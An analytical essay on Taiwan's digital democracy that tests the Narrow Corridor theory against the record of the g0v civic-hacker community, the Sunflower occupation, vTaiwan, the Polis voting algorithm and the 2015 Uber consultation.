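# Taiwan's digital democracy: how civic hackers and the state built technical capacity, and whether the model could oversee advanced AI

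## The claim that state and society grew stronger together

Digital democracy in Taiwan is the collection of tools, offices and customs through which citizens and officials work out public questions together, many of them about technology. It dates from 2012, when volunteer programmers founded g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community that rebuilt government websites its members thought poor. Audrey Tang, a programmer from that community, advised a minister, joined the cabinet in 2016 and became head of a new Ministry of Digital Affairs in August 2022. In the same years, the government opened its own petition platform and assigned officials in each ministry to deal with the public. But activists also fought the government over identity cards and health records.

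Admirers of Taiwan's digital democracy argue that the state and society each became more capable with technology, partly because the other did. This idea comes from a theory in political economy, and a list of successful projects is not enough to meet that theory's test.

### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and James Robinson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, try to explain where liberty comes from. They define liberty as living free from violence and intimidation, and being able to make choices without fear of unreasonable punishment or harsh social sanctions. According to MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, they think liberty requires a state, because somebody has to protect people from domination by their neighbours. But a state strong enough to do that can also dominate them.

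In the Prospect interview *Everywhere people are interested in liberty*, Robinson sorted countries by whether the state or society dominates. He calls a state that dominates society, as in China, a "despotic leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state. Where society dominates the state, as in Yemen or Lebanon, he calls the state an "absent leviathan". People under an absent leviathan escape an overbearing government, but they often live in what the two scholars call a cage of norms, customs that hold down violence by restricting what everyone may do. The "shackled leviathan" lies between these extremes. It can enforce laws and provide services while society keeps it under control. On a chart with society's power on the horizontal axis and the state's power on the vertical axis, shackled states occupy a band around the diagonal called the narrow corridor.

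New problems require a more capable government, which in turn needs closer watching. Acemoglu and Robinson call this race between state and society the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who explains that one must run just to stay in place. Cato Institute's *Shackled Leviathan Keeps Roaming and Growing*, a review of their book *The Narrow Corridor*, says that a country stays in the corridor only if the state's power grows to meet popular demands and society's power grows to keep the state in check. If only the state grows stronger, the country drifts towards despotism, and if only society does, the state becomes too weak to protect anyone.

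The book's leading example developed over centuries. In 511 the Frankish king Clovis combined what remained of Roman administration with the assemblies of the Germanic tribes, and England's Magna Carta came seven centuries later. Taiwan's digital record covers fourteen years, so it can show at most a short stretch of such a race between state and society.

Acemoglu is also wary of explaining liberty by "clever institutional design". He credits people who mobilise, defend their freedoms and set limits on what others impose on them. He and Robinson see even the United States Constitution as the product of a tussle between elites and the people. By that standard, an occasion when the public made the government back down is much stronger evidence than an elegant consultation platform. The Red Queen effect is also a contest between rivals, so friendly cooperation between a ministry and some programmers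 may do a lot of good without being an example of it.

### How the theory reached Taiwan

*Plurality*, a 2024 book by the economist E. Glen Weyl, Tang and a community of contributors, connects the corridor to Taiwan. In *A Widening Gulf*, the chapter that sets out the book's problem, Weyl and Tang argue that information technology narrows the corridor from both sides. Social media, cryptography and some financial technology pose "anti-social" threats, which wear away shared norms and weaken law enforcement. Machine learning, foundation models (large AI models that serve many purposes) and networked devices pose "centralizing" threats, which make surveillance easier and let small groups of engineers set rules for billions of people. The chapter closes by promising the story of Taiwan, which it says "has gone farther than any other" place in making democracy and digital technology allies.

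The chapter uses the corridor to describe the danger and Taiwan as a reason for hope, but it doesn't argue that a Red Queen effect took place in Taiwan. The narrative in Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy* comes closest, because in it society and state take turns, as they would in a race. Volunteers copy and improve government websites, and ministers adopt the improvements. After a mass protest in 2014, the cabinet minister Jaclyn Tsai recruits Tang as a "reverse mentor", a young person who teaches an older official. Tang then gets a seat in the cabinet, and the ministry comes later.

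Weyl and Tang acknowledge that a sequence of turns does not show that one caused the next. They call tracing causal effects "beyond our scope" and expect it to take decades of study. Instead they offer national results, such as economic growth of about 3 per cent a year over a decade, against less than 2 per cent across the OECD's rich countries. These figures are consistent with almost any view of how much digital democracy mattered. Plurality also puts exports of electronics and communications products at roughly 31 per cent of Taiwan's economy, which is reason enough to expect growth with or without the civic hackers.

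The theorists themselves offer little support for the claim. Robinson called Taiwan a modern example of a formerly exclusive system that had become relatively inclusive and open, after the announcement of the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, which he shared with Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. The remark is reported second-hand in a Taipei Times column by Lin Wen-ping, a county councillor, and concerns democratisation in general. Acemoglu wrote *Power and Progress* (2023) with Johnson, not Robinson. According to the summary on MIT's *About Power and Progress*, the book argues that societies have brought the path of technology under control before and may do so again, provided a few technology leaders do not make all the major decisions. Weyl and Tang cite the book on this point. The thesis leaves room for a case like Taiwan's, but it concerns who steers technology, and a country could steer it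 well without its state and society strengthening each other. *Retooling to help democracy revive* (Dizikes, 2026), which describes Acemoglu's newest book, mentions the corridor again alongside wages, unions and the American working class, but does not mention Taiwan.

The one recent attempt to chart the theory also leaves out Taiwan. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four AI models score the power of the state and of society in twelve countries, including China, from 0 to 10 for each decade up to 2020. Adding Taiwan would have settled little, because with scores only once a decade, everything g0v did before the pandemic would be covered by about one data point.

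Expert ratings have a similar weakness. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) combines the judgements of many specialists into indices, including one for the strength of civil society. Songhori found that this index stays high and almost flat for the United States over more than two centuries, and that V-Dem's measure of state authority over territory is near its maximum for most consolidated states. Weyl and Tang report that Taiwan ranks between first and the top 15 per cent in the main democracy indices, including V-Dem's, and that its scores rose substantially over the decade. This rise means that experts judge Taiwan more democratic, but it does not show whether volunteers can check a government database or why anything changed.

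### The political setting

In 1949 the Kuomintang (KMT), the Nationalist party that had lost the Chinese civil war, moved its government to Taiwan along with two million soldiers and civilians. It imposed martial law on the eight million people already there. Martial law ended only in 1987, according to TIME's profile of Tang. Lee Teng-hui won the first direct presidential election in 1996, the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) took the presidency in 2000, and the KMT won it back in 2008, according to Plurality's *A View from Yushan*. The DPP returned to power in 2016. Many of the people who built Taiwan's civic software were therefore born before it became a democracy.

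The constitution divides government into five branches, each called a Yuan. The Executive Yuan is the cabinet, led by a premier whom the president appoints. The Legislative Yuan is the single-chamber parliament. The cabinet can open a website or start a consultation on its own authority, but it needs the legislature to pass new laws and approve its budget. The Constitutional Court can bind both, as it did in 2017 when it gave the government two years to legalise same-sex marriage.

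China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, and the two main parties disagree about how to deal with this. DPP supporters see closer links as a threat to Taiwan's democracy, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *10 years on* (2024), while the KMT has favoured closer economic ties. The dispute escalated on 18 March 2014, when students occupied the legislature to stop a trade agreement with China. They stayed until 10 April. Carnegie Council's *Taiwan's Student Sunflower Movement* (2014), an interview with two of the leaders, records that they withdrew after the government promised to postpone ratification. For the theory, this is a very clear case of society stopping the state. It happened before the government had opened its own participation platform, so the public's power to refuse did not come from the later tools.

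Since 2024 the government has been divided. The DPP's Lai Ching-te won the presidency that January, but the party lost its majority in the legislature, where the KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party can outvote it. Digital bills and ministry budgets now need opposition votes. This also makes recent events harder to interpret, because a bill may fail due to party rivalry, with little influence from civic groups.

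### What would count as growth

Catalyst's *Book Review* criticizes Acemoglu and Robinson for never sufficiently defining "society". This matters a good deal when studying a single country, where almost any active association could be taken as evidence that society is growing stronger, so narrower terms help. State technical capacity is a government's ability to understand, build, test and regulate technology with its own staff, data and legal powers. Civic technical capacity is the ability of people outside government to build tools, analyse data and contest official technology. Co-evolution means that both grow and that each causes part of the other's growth.

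The state's capacity can be judged by its staff, budgets, legal powers and working systems, and some of these can grow while others shrink. In a June 2022 interview on archive.tw (2022), two months before the digital ministry opened, Tang said that Taiwan's economic boom had made it hard for the state to keep digital staff, because the chipmaker TSMC and other firms were competing for the same people. A new ministry with a budget but unfilled posts would add less capacity than its founding suggests. Civic capacity can be judged by volunteers, funding, tools and independence. Independence is the hardest to observe, since a group that lives on government grants may keep all its programmers and still lose its willingness to object.

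Four questions then apply to each case:

1. Did state capacity rise? New staff, money, powers or lasting systems count. An announcement does not.
2. Did civic capacity rise? It did if people outside government could afterwards do something they could not do before, and could do it without permission.
3. Did one cause the other? There has to be a traceable step, such as a ministry adopting volunteers' code or volunteers building on newly released data.
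4. Could society still stop the state? The best evidence is an actual attempt, in which officials gave up something they wanted.

The claim of a Red Queen effect holds only if the answer to all four questions is yes. If only the first three answers were yes, a country would have competent officials and cooperative volunteers, which an authoritarian government might also want.

### Other ways to explain the record

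Taiwan may have had a strong state all along. The KMT cut farm rents to 37.5 per cent of the harvest in 1949, released public land in 1951 and broke up large estates in 1953. Plurality attributes the reforms' success to Chiang Kai-shek, the dictator at the time, having no ties to the local elites who stood to lose. The reforms show that the government had administrative reach long before anyone wrote civic software. Plurality puts the state's tax take at 11 per cent of national income, against an OECD average of 34, so it was not large in every sense. Still, the older state deserves much of the credit for any celebrated project that ran on official systems built before g0v.

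The threat from China could explain why both the state and society grew stronger. Fear of China might have led officials to hire engineers and citizens to volunteer, without either group causing the other's effort. In a conversation on archive.tw, Tang names this threat as a cause, along with the legitimacy that civil society earned through disaster relief even under martial law. But the threat was present throughout the period, so it cannot by itself explain why some projects flourished and others collapsed.

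A less flattering reading is that the government co-opted the activists. The Consilience Project says the government chose to bring confrontational but broadly sympathetic activists into its official structure when it could have shut them out. RadicalxChange's *Taiwan Grassroots Digital Democracy That Works* describes the same step as a success that made outside tools part of how Taiwan is governed. In a transcript that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published, Tang says the public sector should amplify norms that civil society sets. All three agree on what happened but disagree on whether the activists could still oppose the government afterwards, which only later conflicts can show.

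Finally, much of the record may be the work of one gifted person. Tang supported the live-streaming of the 2014 occupation, then advised the KMT government, served as a minister under the DPP and left the digital ministry in 2024. If the practices faded after Tang left, this explanation becomes more plausible.

Tang is also the most frequent witness to these events. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) introduces Tang as Taiwan's cyber ambassador-at-large, so Tang's interest is official as well as personal. Many accounts that look independent trace back to Tang and Weyl. Weyl founded RadicalxChange, and when the organisation New_ Public ran admiring excerpts from the book, its editor disclosed in *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy* (Kramer) that Weyl sat on its advisory board. Weyl and Tang do record setbacks, including a fall in participation in vTaiwan, the volunteers'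 consultation process, but a claim that rests on Tang alone still needs a second source.

Participation figures also need care. *Civic Technology Can Help Stop a Pandemic*, an essay that drew much of its analysis from interviews with g0v leaders, put participation in vTaiwan at almost half the country's population. The book *Plurality* puts it at about 200,000 people at its peak, or 1 per cent of the population. The larger figure probably refers to Join, the government's own platform, which according to the book has reached roughly half the population over its lifetime.

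## g0v: volunteers who rebuilt government services

In October 2012 Taiwan's government released a 40-second video to promote an economic "Power-Up Plan". The video repeatedly told viewers that the plan was too complicated to explain and that they should just follow instructions. According to g0v's own history of its first year, so many viewers reported the video as abuse that YouTube's automated system labeled it a scam and suspended the government's account for two days.

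The video was back online on 19 October, just before Yahoo Open Hack Day, a 24-hour programming contest with 64 teams. One team of four was angry enough to drop its planned shopping site and chart the national budget instead. The chart showed each agency's spending as a shape of proportional size, and visitors could rate the items and strike out any they thought a rip-off. The team won NT$50,000 and spent it on its own hackathon, a day for people to meet and build software together. On 1 December volunteers filled an 80-seat auditorium for the event at Academia Sinica, the national research academy.

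CL Kao, one of the four, had meanwhile registered a web domain with "g0v" where Taiwanese government addresses have "gov". Anyone who changed that character in an official address could land on a volunteer version of the same service. In an interview with Frenkiel (2016), *Civic Hacking and our Political Future*, Audrey Tang called the volunteer version of the legislature's site a "shadow parliament". The legislature spread its papers over four online systems, in formats that programs could not easily process. Volunteers turned them into a site where readers could follow a bill and see its changes to existing law side by side.

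Programmers fork a project when they copy it and develop the copy differently. If the owners of the original like the changes, they can merge them into it. g0v applied this idea to government. It would build a better version of a service, give it away and wait for officials to adopt it.

Officials could also fight a fork, as the Ministry of the Interior did with the first one. A new law required buyers and sellers to register the real price of property, and the ministry opened a site for the records on 16 October 2012. The site was down for much of the month. Within three days, four Google engineers had put the same records on a working map, reportedly for NT$500. Simon Chang, a cabinet minister who had worked at Google, invited them to a meeting. But after the press compared their budget with the ministry's, the ministry blamed their automated downloads for the site's crashes. In November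 it replaced the street addresses on its site with images of text, which made the data much harder to copy, and the engineers' map closed soon afterwards. The ministry did not release the data without restrictions until 2015.

### Three projects

The budget project had the easiest problem to solve, because the figures were already public but hard to read. Its first official user was the Taipei city government. Ko Wen-je, an independent, won the mayoralty in late 2014 and invited g0v participants onto a task force, and the city then launched a site that displayed its budget in the same way. After the change of government in 2016, the cabinet opened a similar site for national spending, according to a case study by European Democracy Hub. This merge left the state with a lasting public tool. In 2025 OpenFun, a company founded by the long-time g0v volunteer Ronny Wang, launched another open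 budget platform, and a session at g0v Summit, the community's conference, examined how far budget disclosure had really come since 2012.

The Ministry of Education's standard Mandarin dictionary, with more than 160,000 entries, had been online since 1996 on a site that had barely changed, and the ministry forbade anyone to redistribute the contents. On the eve of the second hackathon, in January 2013, an open-source advocate named Ping Yeh called on g0v to copy the whole dictionary. More than 30 people worked through the night, and by the next day they had published the complete data in structured form, along with trial websites and apps.

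After what had happened to the property map, the volunteers prepared for a legal fight. They claimed fair use under Taiwan's copyright law and gave up all rights in their own work so that the education ministry could take it over at any time. In a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang later described the project as civil disobedience. After months of deliberation, the education ministry accepted the fair-use claim and worked with the volunteers to add its dictionaries of Taiwanese Holo and Hakka, two other languages spoken in Taiwan. By the end of 2013, the resulting dictionary, MoeDict, had over 100,000 regular mobile phone users. European Democracy Hub reports that more than 500 volunteers also checked the official text and identified over 4,000 faulty entries.

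In 2015 the ministry accepted the volunteers' argument about access and began offering the data for download itself, under a licence that allows copying but not the publication of altered versions.

The campaign-finance project met the most resistance. Candidates have had to disclose their donors since 2004, but the Control Yuan, the government's audit and oversight branch, kept the reports on paper. Citizens had to visit during office hours to read them, and could print pages but not photograph them. In 2014 a campaign group brought the printed accounts of seven politicians to a g0v hackathon because it could not process so much paper.

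The volunteers scanned the pages and built a site where each visitor could spend a few seconds typing in what a small piece of a scan showed. Software then reassembled the answers. *Civic Hacking* (Claire and Etblue, 2019), an account by two g0v participants, reports that the crowd finished 2,637 documents within 24 hours. European Democracy Hub puts the eventual total at 300,000 records.

Legislators proposed a bill that year to put the records online, but it failed. The effort stalled until 2017, when the news company Mirror Media worked with g0v on a new round of disclosures and drew public attention to the issue. The legislature changed the law in 2018, and the Control Yuan agreed to an open data platform in 2019.

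The anthropologist Mei-Chun Lee, who studied the project, argues that its political significance lies more in the practice of opening up the data together than in any "facts" the data yielded. *Free the Data from the Birdcage* (Lee, 2020) describes it as a new kind of digital citizenship. That may be right about what the volunteers gained, but the law changed after journalists used the data, which they could do because the files had stayed public for three years after the bill failed. People outside government gained an ability that officials had withheld, and an official body gave up a restriction it had defended. The volunteers could not have ended the restriction alone, since that took reporters and a vote in the legislature.

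These three are also among the successes, and the handful of projects that appear in nearly every account of g0v are not typical. Claire and Etblue say that only a few g0v projects last long enough to reach their goal, and that the campaign-finance project was one of the rare ones to win its case. By its tenth anniversary the community counted more than 850 projects, according to Tiff and analeigh in *萬名 g0v 數位公民協作改變社會 十年磨出數位民主新模式*.

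### Organisation and money

g0v has no legal existence and, officially, no members. Its manifesto says that each project governs itself and that nobody represents the whole. Contributors have to release their results under open licences. A newcomer to a hackathon gets a name card and stickers that show what skills he or she has, such as coding, design or law. People with an idea present it briefly and then look for others with the stickers they need. In 2019 Claire and Etblue put attendance at about 130 each time, with one event every two months.

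More than nine in ten of g0v's first participants were engineers. *Plurality* now describes the typical crowd as mostly non-technical and nearly balanced between men and women, but European Democracy Hub notes a continuing worry that young, educated men dominate. Career officials also take part. Tang says in an archive.tw transcript that section chiefs participated under pseudonyms, and that the government adopted some of the work because it was free of copyright. If so, the government's adoption of g0v's work began in part with civil servants who wanted better tools than their own offices would build.

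Although g0v's projects are leaderless, a steering committee leads Jothon, the working group that has organised the hackathons and raised the money since 2014. Under the rules in g0v Jothon's *g0v 揪松團工作計畫與治理機制*, people join the committee by invitation, with the consent of two further members. At the end of 2023 the committee had seven members, three of whom had co-founded g0v. An established charity, the Open Culture Foundation, acts as Jothon's legal body and handles donations, employment and insurance.

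Jothon's income comes from regular and one-off donations, merchandise, event sponsors and the surplus from its separate projects. This income is insecure, and in 2024 Jothon ran a campaign to save the hackathons by cutting costs and appealing for monthly donors. For the May 2025 hackathon it relied on a sponsor that was itself raising money on a cryptocurrency donation site, according to g0v Jothon's *20250525 g0v hackath67n Hackathon Sponsorship & Collaboration Document* (2025). The money was to cover the venue, food, prizes and the staff who prepare and run the day, while the people who write code at these events are mostly unpaid.

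Foreign money matters more for Taiwan's wider civil society. Global Taiwan Institute (2026) says the groups resisting Chinese interference have relied on communities of civic-minded software engineers and, in recent years, on funding from Western countries.

### The occupation of the legislature

g0v was fifteen months old when the student occupation of March 2014, known as the Sunflower movement, began. Ten days earlier it had held an accidental rehearsal. Tang told Frenkiel that a team which normally wired up programmers' conferences had provided the internet connection for an anti-nuclear march. The weather was so bad that the team used its spare bandwidth to broadcast the speeches, and more people watched online than stood in front of the stage. The same equipment then went to the legislature.

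Volunteers streamed video from inside and outside the building and published transcripts. One g0v site gathered information about the protest in one place and helped organisers send people and supplies where they were needed. Another showed citizens how to contact their district's legislator. According to European Democracy Hub, volunteers also built tools for monitoring the police and distributing donations.

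Tang believes that the cameras kept both protesters and police calm, and that events escalated more readily where nobody was watching, as when protesters tried to occupy the cabinet's offices. But Tang also says the occupation lasted as long as it did because the parliament building was very hard to attack. The students and their supporters won the concession, and the volunteers helped in a smaller but real way by making the protest easier to run and far easier to follow.

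The occupation made g0v famous at home. Claire and Etblue say that hackathons afterwards drew more people, from more varied backgrounds, and European Democracy Hub found that more non-specialists were willing to join in. The ruling KMT did badly in the local elections that November, and Ko was elected mayor of Taipei. The minister Jaclyn Tsai went to a g0v hackathon to ask for a tool, which became vTaiwan.

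This fits the Red Queen idea better than anything else in g0v's early record, because officials sought help after society had beaten them. The fit is imperfect because some officials were interested before the occupation. Chang had invited the map engineers to talk in 2012, and the education ministry had reached an agreement over the dictionary in 2013. The protest's legacy in party politics was weaker. None of the parties founded in its wake won a seat in the legislature in 2024, according to Hong Kong Free Press.

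### Unpaid work and independence

As the government became more receptive to g0v, participants began to worry about what they might lose. The worry became urgent when Tang joined the cabinet in 2016. European Democracy Hub calls Tang a co-founder, but Tang told Frenkiel about joining two months after g0v started. Either way, Tang was one of its most active participants and brought some of its ideas into government.

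Lee (2021), who wrote a doctoral thesis on g0v, says in *Mei-Chun Lee takes the page 99 test* that Tang's appointment let Tang push open data further from within, but also made openness an official programme, which "devours g0v's political space". Volunteers who demand transparency are no longer obviously in opposition when a government minister already champions it. Lee found that they improvised what Lee calls a parasitic position, partly inside the system and partly outside it, so that they could cooperate and still resist.

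European Democracy Hub describes the same history as a successful move from protest into institutions, and finds no sign that closer ties with government have made the volunteers less resourceful. Its main example is a site for reporting illegal factories on farmland, which an environmental group proposed at a hackathon in 2020. More than 50 programmers joined, and the site had received over 4,200 reports by June 2022. The project put pressure on officials, but the government had already promised to move those factories by 2016 and had failed because of the owners' lobbying. Holding a government to its own promise is easier than opposing something it wants, so the example does not fully answer Lee.

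In *Labours of g0v*, an essay based on fieldwork at the hackathons, Su asks why people would give up a Saturday to write more software when Taiwanese employees already work some of the longest hours in the world, often with unpaid overtime. Participants spoke of public purpose, of seeing their skills do some good outside an employer's plans, and of fun. One cited the philosopher Hannah Arendt to insist that "activists are not workers", which would make talk of wages a mistake. Another pointed to a proposal to reward contributors in a community currency. Su does not choose between these views, but stresses that the visible projects also depend on people who organise and look after others, and that their work is easy to overlook.

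The government pays for some civic technology, though not much. The digital ministry runs a programme that pairs volunteer teams with public agencies. For 2026 it offered each of four development teams vouchers or prizes worth NT$300,000, according to National Taiwan Normal University (2026), and required them to publish the results for others to reuse. Under the terms, this is a participation incentive, and it would not pay a team of engineers for long. The Presidential Hackathon (2026), the state's annual contest, has attracted 1,339 proposals and produced 41 winning teams in eight years. Each winning team in the current round receives NT$200,000. Civil servants enter too, so the state pays for some of this work, but it must get much of it for free.

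The ministry also commissioned *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy* (Liu and Chiang, 2024), which uses interviews and documents to compare nine civic-technology communities and projects, four in Taiwan, three in Japan and two in South Korea. Code for Japan has a core team of 20 part-time members, works with 67 local groups and helps to train civil servants. The two South Korean groups, NullFull and Code for Korea, are loosely organised volunteer communities much like g0v. Taiwan is therefore not unusual in having programmers who volunteer for public causes.

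Liu and Chiang found the same difficulties in all three countries. Partnerships depend on political will and can lapse when it shifts. Officials have trouble moving from publishing information to making decisions with citizens, and rules on contracts and evaluation are poorly suited to volunteers. g0v's structure makes contracting even harder, because a ministry has nobody to sign a contract with. Liu and Chiang also describe slow decisions and too few experienced people on some projects. Their advice to the government, which paid for the study, includes using the volunteers' tools in its own offices and interfering as little as possible in how the groups run.

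Participants usually answer fears of capture by pointing to open licences. Kirby Wu, another co-founder, told a programmers' conference in 2013 that these licences let people carry on each other's projects. If a project gets too close to a ministry, anyone can copy the code, leave and start again. Liu and Chiang accept a version of this argument, that a community with many centres can survive political threats and the departure of individuals.

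The campaign-finance files support the answer, since others could pick them up after the first attempt failed. The property map shows the answer's limits. When the ministry changed the data, the map's makers still had all their code, but it was of little use without the data. A licence also cannot replace experienced people, some of whom have gone to work for the state. Isabel Hou, a lawyer, sat on Jothon's steering committee from 2016 to 2025 and is now a deputy minister, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Deputy Minister Isabel Hou*. In the notes of a talk in g0v Summit's *Squad Up with the Government for the Next Boss Fight* (2026), a deputy digital minister, evidently Hou, describes how to bring g0v's way of working into government.

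That transfer may well make the ministry more capable. Claire and Etblue point to a harder problem: policy can't be tried and discarded as easily as software. They argue that open collaboration works best when a proposal does not contradict the existing system. A proposal that threatens those in power leads to a political struggle that better code will not settle.

### The community in 2025 and 2026

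The pandemic interrupted the meetings that all this depends on, although volunteers worked online on projects such as the mask map. g0v Summit (2024) wrote that the community had to rebuild its momentum and connections. More than 600 people came to the 2024 summit. Attendance at the hackathons has since been uneven. Jothon expected about 70 people in May 2025, but all 180 places were taken at an event on disaster resilience that September, according to g0v Jothon's *g0v Hackath69n* (2025). The seventy-third hackathon took place on 31 May 2026. Jothon now also helps to run a small community space in Taipei and has begun a database of Taiwanese civic-technology projects, according to g0v Jothon's *Jothon 簡介文字 for g0v Summit 2026* (2026).

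The old question about free labour has come up again in disaster relief. After floods in Guangfu township, a team with no formal technical training used Google Maps to show where residents needed help, and reworked the map three times in ten days. Its members told the g0v Summit in 2026 that they had planned their exit from the start, and that once the emergency was over they closed the project and sent its users to local organisations. Another session discussed where the state's duties end and citizens' responsibility begins, and whether officials were in effect outsourcing their work to the public.

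Cooperation has not ended the disagreements. At the same conference, visitors could check in with the digital ministry's new electronic wallet, an open-source project that the organisers praised, and attend a workshop critical of legal amendments that would let the government block websites directly in an emergency. The cabinet approved the amendments in December 2025.

Ronny Wang's monthly meetings on parliamentary data are perhaps the best recent sign of independence. Wang started them in June 2024, and they have continued even though the open-parliament plan that the legislature adopted with civic groups has stalled. Journalists, campaigners and legislators' assistants come to learn how to search bills and budgets for things that others have missed.

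## vTaiwan and the regulation of Uber

In December 2014, eight months after the students left the legislature, the minister Jaclyn Tsai asked volunteers at a g0v hackathon to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy rationally. Tsai, a lawyer, had been general counsel of IBM in Greater China before joining the cabinet to handle rules for the internet economy. *vTaiwan* (Barry, 2016) reports that she offered "binding consultation" in return, meaning the government would follow what the platform's users agreed on. Dozens of volunteers accepted and put vTaiwan online within weeks (the "v" stands for "virtual").

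The government needed the help because polls put confidence in the president barely above single digits. Barry thinks legislators went along mainly to show goodwill after protesters occupied their building. Tsai also had a practical motive. The minister came from the technology industry and thought it absurd to be told repeatedly that any new internet rule would take three to five years.

The promise was weaker than "binding" suggests. In Tsai's description, the volunteers set the rules of discussion and ministries had to answer any question within seven days. An online consensus settled the matter, and if none formed, the organisers held a livestreamed meeting. By 2016 Barry was describing a softer commitment, not required by law, under which the government either acted on the points of consensus or explained, point by point, why it could not yet do so.

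The first topic was a new legal form for small, closely held companies. It drew about 200 suggestions, 2,000 livestream viewers and 20 in-person participants. According to Barry, the consultation opened on 1 February 2015 and parliament adopted the result on 1 May.

### From proposal to draft

Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) divides the process into four stages, though organisers can send an issue back to an earlier one.

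The vTaiwan process starts with a proposal at a weekly meeting, held both online and in person. Officials, lawyers, programmers and journalists have attended these meetings. An issue goes forward only if the responsible government body agrees to discuss it and a volunteer facilitator adopts it, so a ministry could keep a subject out of vTaiwan by declining to discuss it.

The opinion stage lasts about a month. Organisers publish the official background documents with a glossary, and staff of the government-affiliated Science and Technology Law Institute rewrite the jargon. The people affected answer questionnaires about what they know of the issue and who else should take part. At first, the discussion ran on Discourse, an ordinary forum program, where each ministry had an account. Three volunteers moderated it full time, but usually only tens of people were consulted on a topic. CL Kao,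 the g0v co-founder, then introduced Polis, which had just helped open-source conference organisers end a quarrel among themselves. Barry says participation rose a hundredfold.

In the deliberation stage, organisers invite officials, experts and the main interested parties to a meeting and broadcast it. The facilitator begins with the online results, and viewers send questions by chat. Tsai said that volunteers posted a full transcript online two or three hours later. In the last stage, officials and participants turn the rough consensus into a draft, which may be a guideline, a regulation or a bill for the legislature.

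### How Polis works

Colin Megill and a few friends in Seattle created Polis after the Occupy and Arab Spring protests of 2011. Participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's, one at a time. They cannot reply to each other. Audrey Tang told MIT Technology Review that this takes away much of the motive for trolling (*The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*, 2018).

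*Polis*, a 2021 paper by the software's makers (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues), explains the calculation. The software keeps a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records an agree vote as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

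With 196 statements to vote on, each person is a point in a space of 196 dimensions. Polis reduces this to a two-dimensional map by principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which the votes vary most. Each direction is a weighted mix of statements. People who voted alike appear close together on the map. Polis fills in missing votes with averages, which pulls infrequent voters towards the middle. It therefore multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of C/Cₚ, where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 49 of the 196 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as before the correction.

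Polis then finds groups on the map using k-means clustering. This method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps. Polis tries every number of groups from two to five and chooses the one that makes the groups most compact and best separated. It changes the number of groups it displays only after the same number has come out best four times in a row.

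Finally, Polis scores each statement for agreement across the groups. For every group, it calculates

(agree votes + 1) / (votes cast + 2)

and then multiplies the results together. The added 1 and 2 set a group's value at one half before anybody votes, and they stop a single early vote from looking like unanimity. Suppose that 500 people fall into groups of 400 and 100, and all of them vote on two statements:

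| Statement | Agree, group of 400 | Agree, group of 100 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | 20 | 76% | 361/402 × 21/102 ≈ 0.18 |
| B | 280 | 68 | 69.6% | 281/402 × 69/102 ≈ 0.47 |

Statement A wins a simple vote count, but Statement B has the higher score because a large majority of the smaller group rejects A. The score gives the two groups equal weight despite their sizes, which Small and colleagues present as protection against the tyranny of the majority.

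This protection depends on how people are clustered. If the same 500 people had fallen into two groups of 250, with the opponents of each statement spread evenly between them, A would have won by about 0.57 to 0.48. If a minority is too scattered to form a cluster, the score protects it no better than an ordinary vote would. The score also doesn't measure how much people care, so a bland statement that most people accept can easily beat one that addresses the real conflict.

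Polis is also more likely to show people statements that have won agreement, that few people skip, that help to place voters on the map, or that are new. A statement nobody has voted on gets a ninefold boost for novelty, which falls to twofold after 15 votes. The people who vote on a statement are therefore not a random sample of the public or of the participants. vTaiwan's page for the Uber poll, *UberX 自用車載客*, stated that the system was meant to find different groups and shared opinions and was not a headcount.

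### The Uber consultation

Uber had registered in Taiwan as an information technology company, and its drivers carried passengers without taxi licences. The transport ministry had ordered Uber to stop, but the service continued. Uber was vTaiwan's twelfth topic. In a transcript on archive.tw, Tang says the existing process did not work for this topic because its legitimacy depended on every domestic stakeholder showing up and agreeing. Polis gave the organisers another way to show that an agreement had public support.

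The poll opened on 15 July 2015 and ran for a month. Its question was whether UberX, the service that used private cars, needed to follow the same laws as taxis and car-rental firms. Moats and Tseng's *Sorting a Public?* reports 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per person, based on daily data that a Polis employee recomputed for them. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* gives 3,000 participants, but the lower figure comes from the voting records.

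Polis divided voters into four groups on the first day, three on the second and two by the third. The software's makers describe the last two as for and against Uber. Tseng, in *Algorithmic empowerment*, labels the first four groups "taxi", "Uber", "government" and "user", but Moats and Tseng call their character unclear.

Many statements on the second day demanded that the transport ministry enforce the law. A moderator deleted four of them, possibly for being too long, and probably wrote a shorter version. It said that the government should simply suspend Uber's business and that citizens need not give their opinions. By the end, it had more disagree votes than any other statement.

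Accounts differ on how large the two groups were. MIT Technology Review says the anti-Uber group was at first about twice the size of the pro-Uber group. Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* summarises a 2016 post in which Tang put the anti-Uber group at 45 per cent. By 14 August the pro-Uber group appeared to be larger, but new voters had kept arriving, so the shift does not show that anyone changed their mind.

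In an archive.tw transcript, Tang says that after about a week each side had settled on a more moderate argument. One group argued that the ministry had a duty to fine all unlicensed drivers equally. The other pointed out that taxi drivers in the big cities had to join a single fleet, while Uber would let them work for several. Tang says this second argument won over some taxi drivers.

Seven statements ended with almost universal approval, including calls for fair regulation, registration of private passenger vehicles, and freedom for drivers to join several fleets and platforms. MIT Technology Review reports that competition for support led the groups' members to start writing about concerns everybody shared, such as safety and insurance, and to refine the wording to win more votes.

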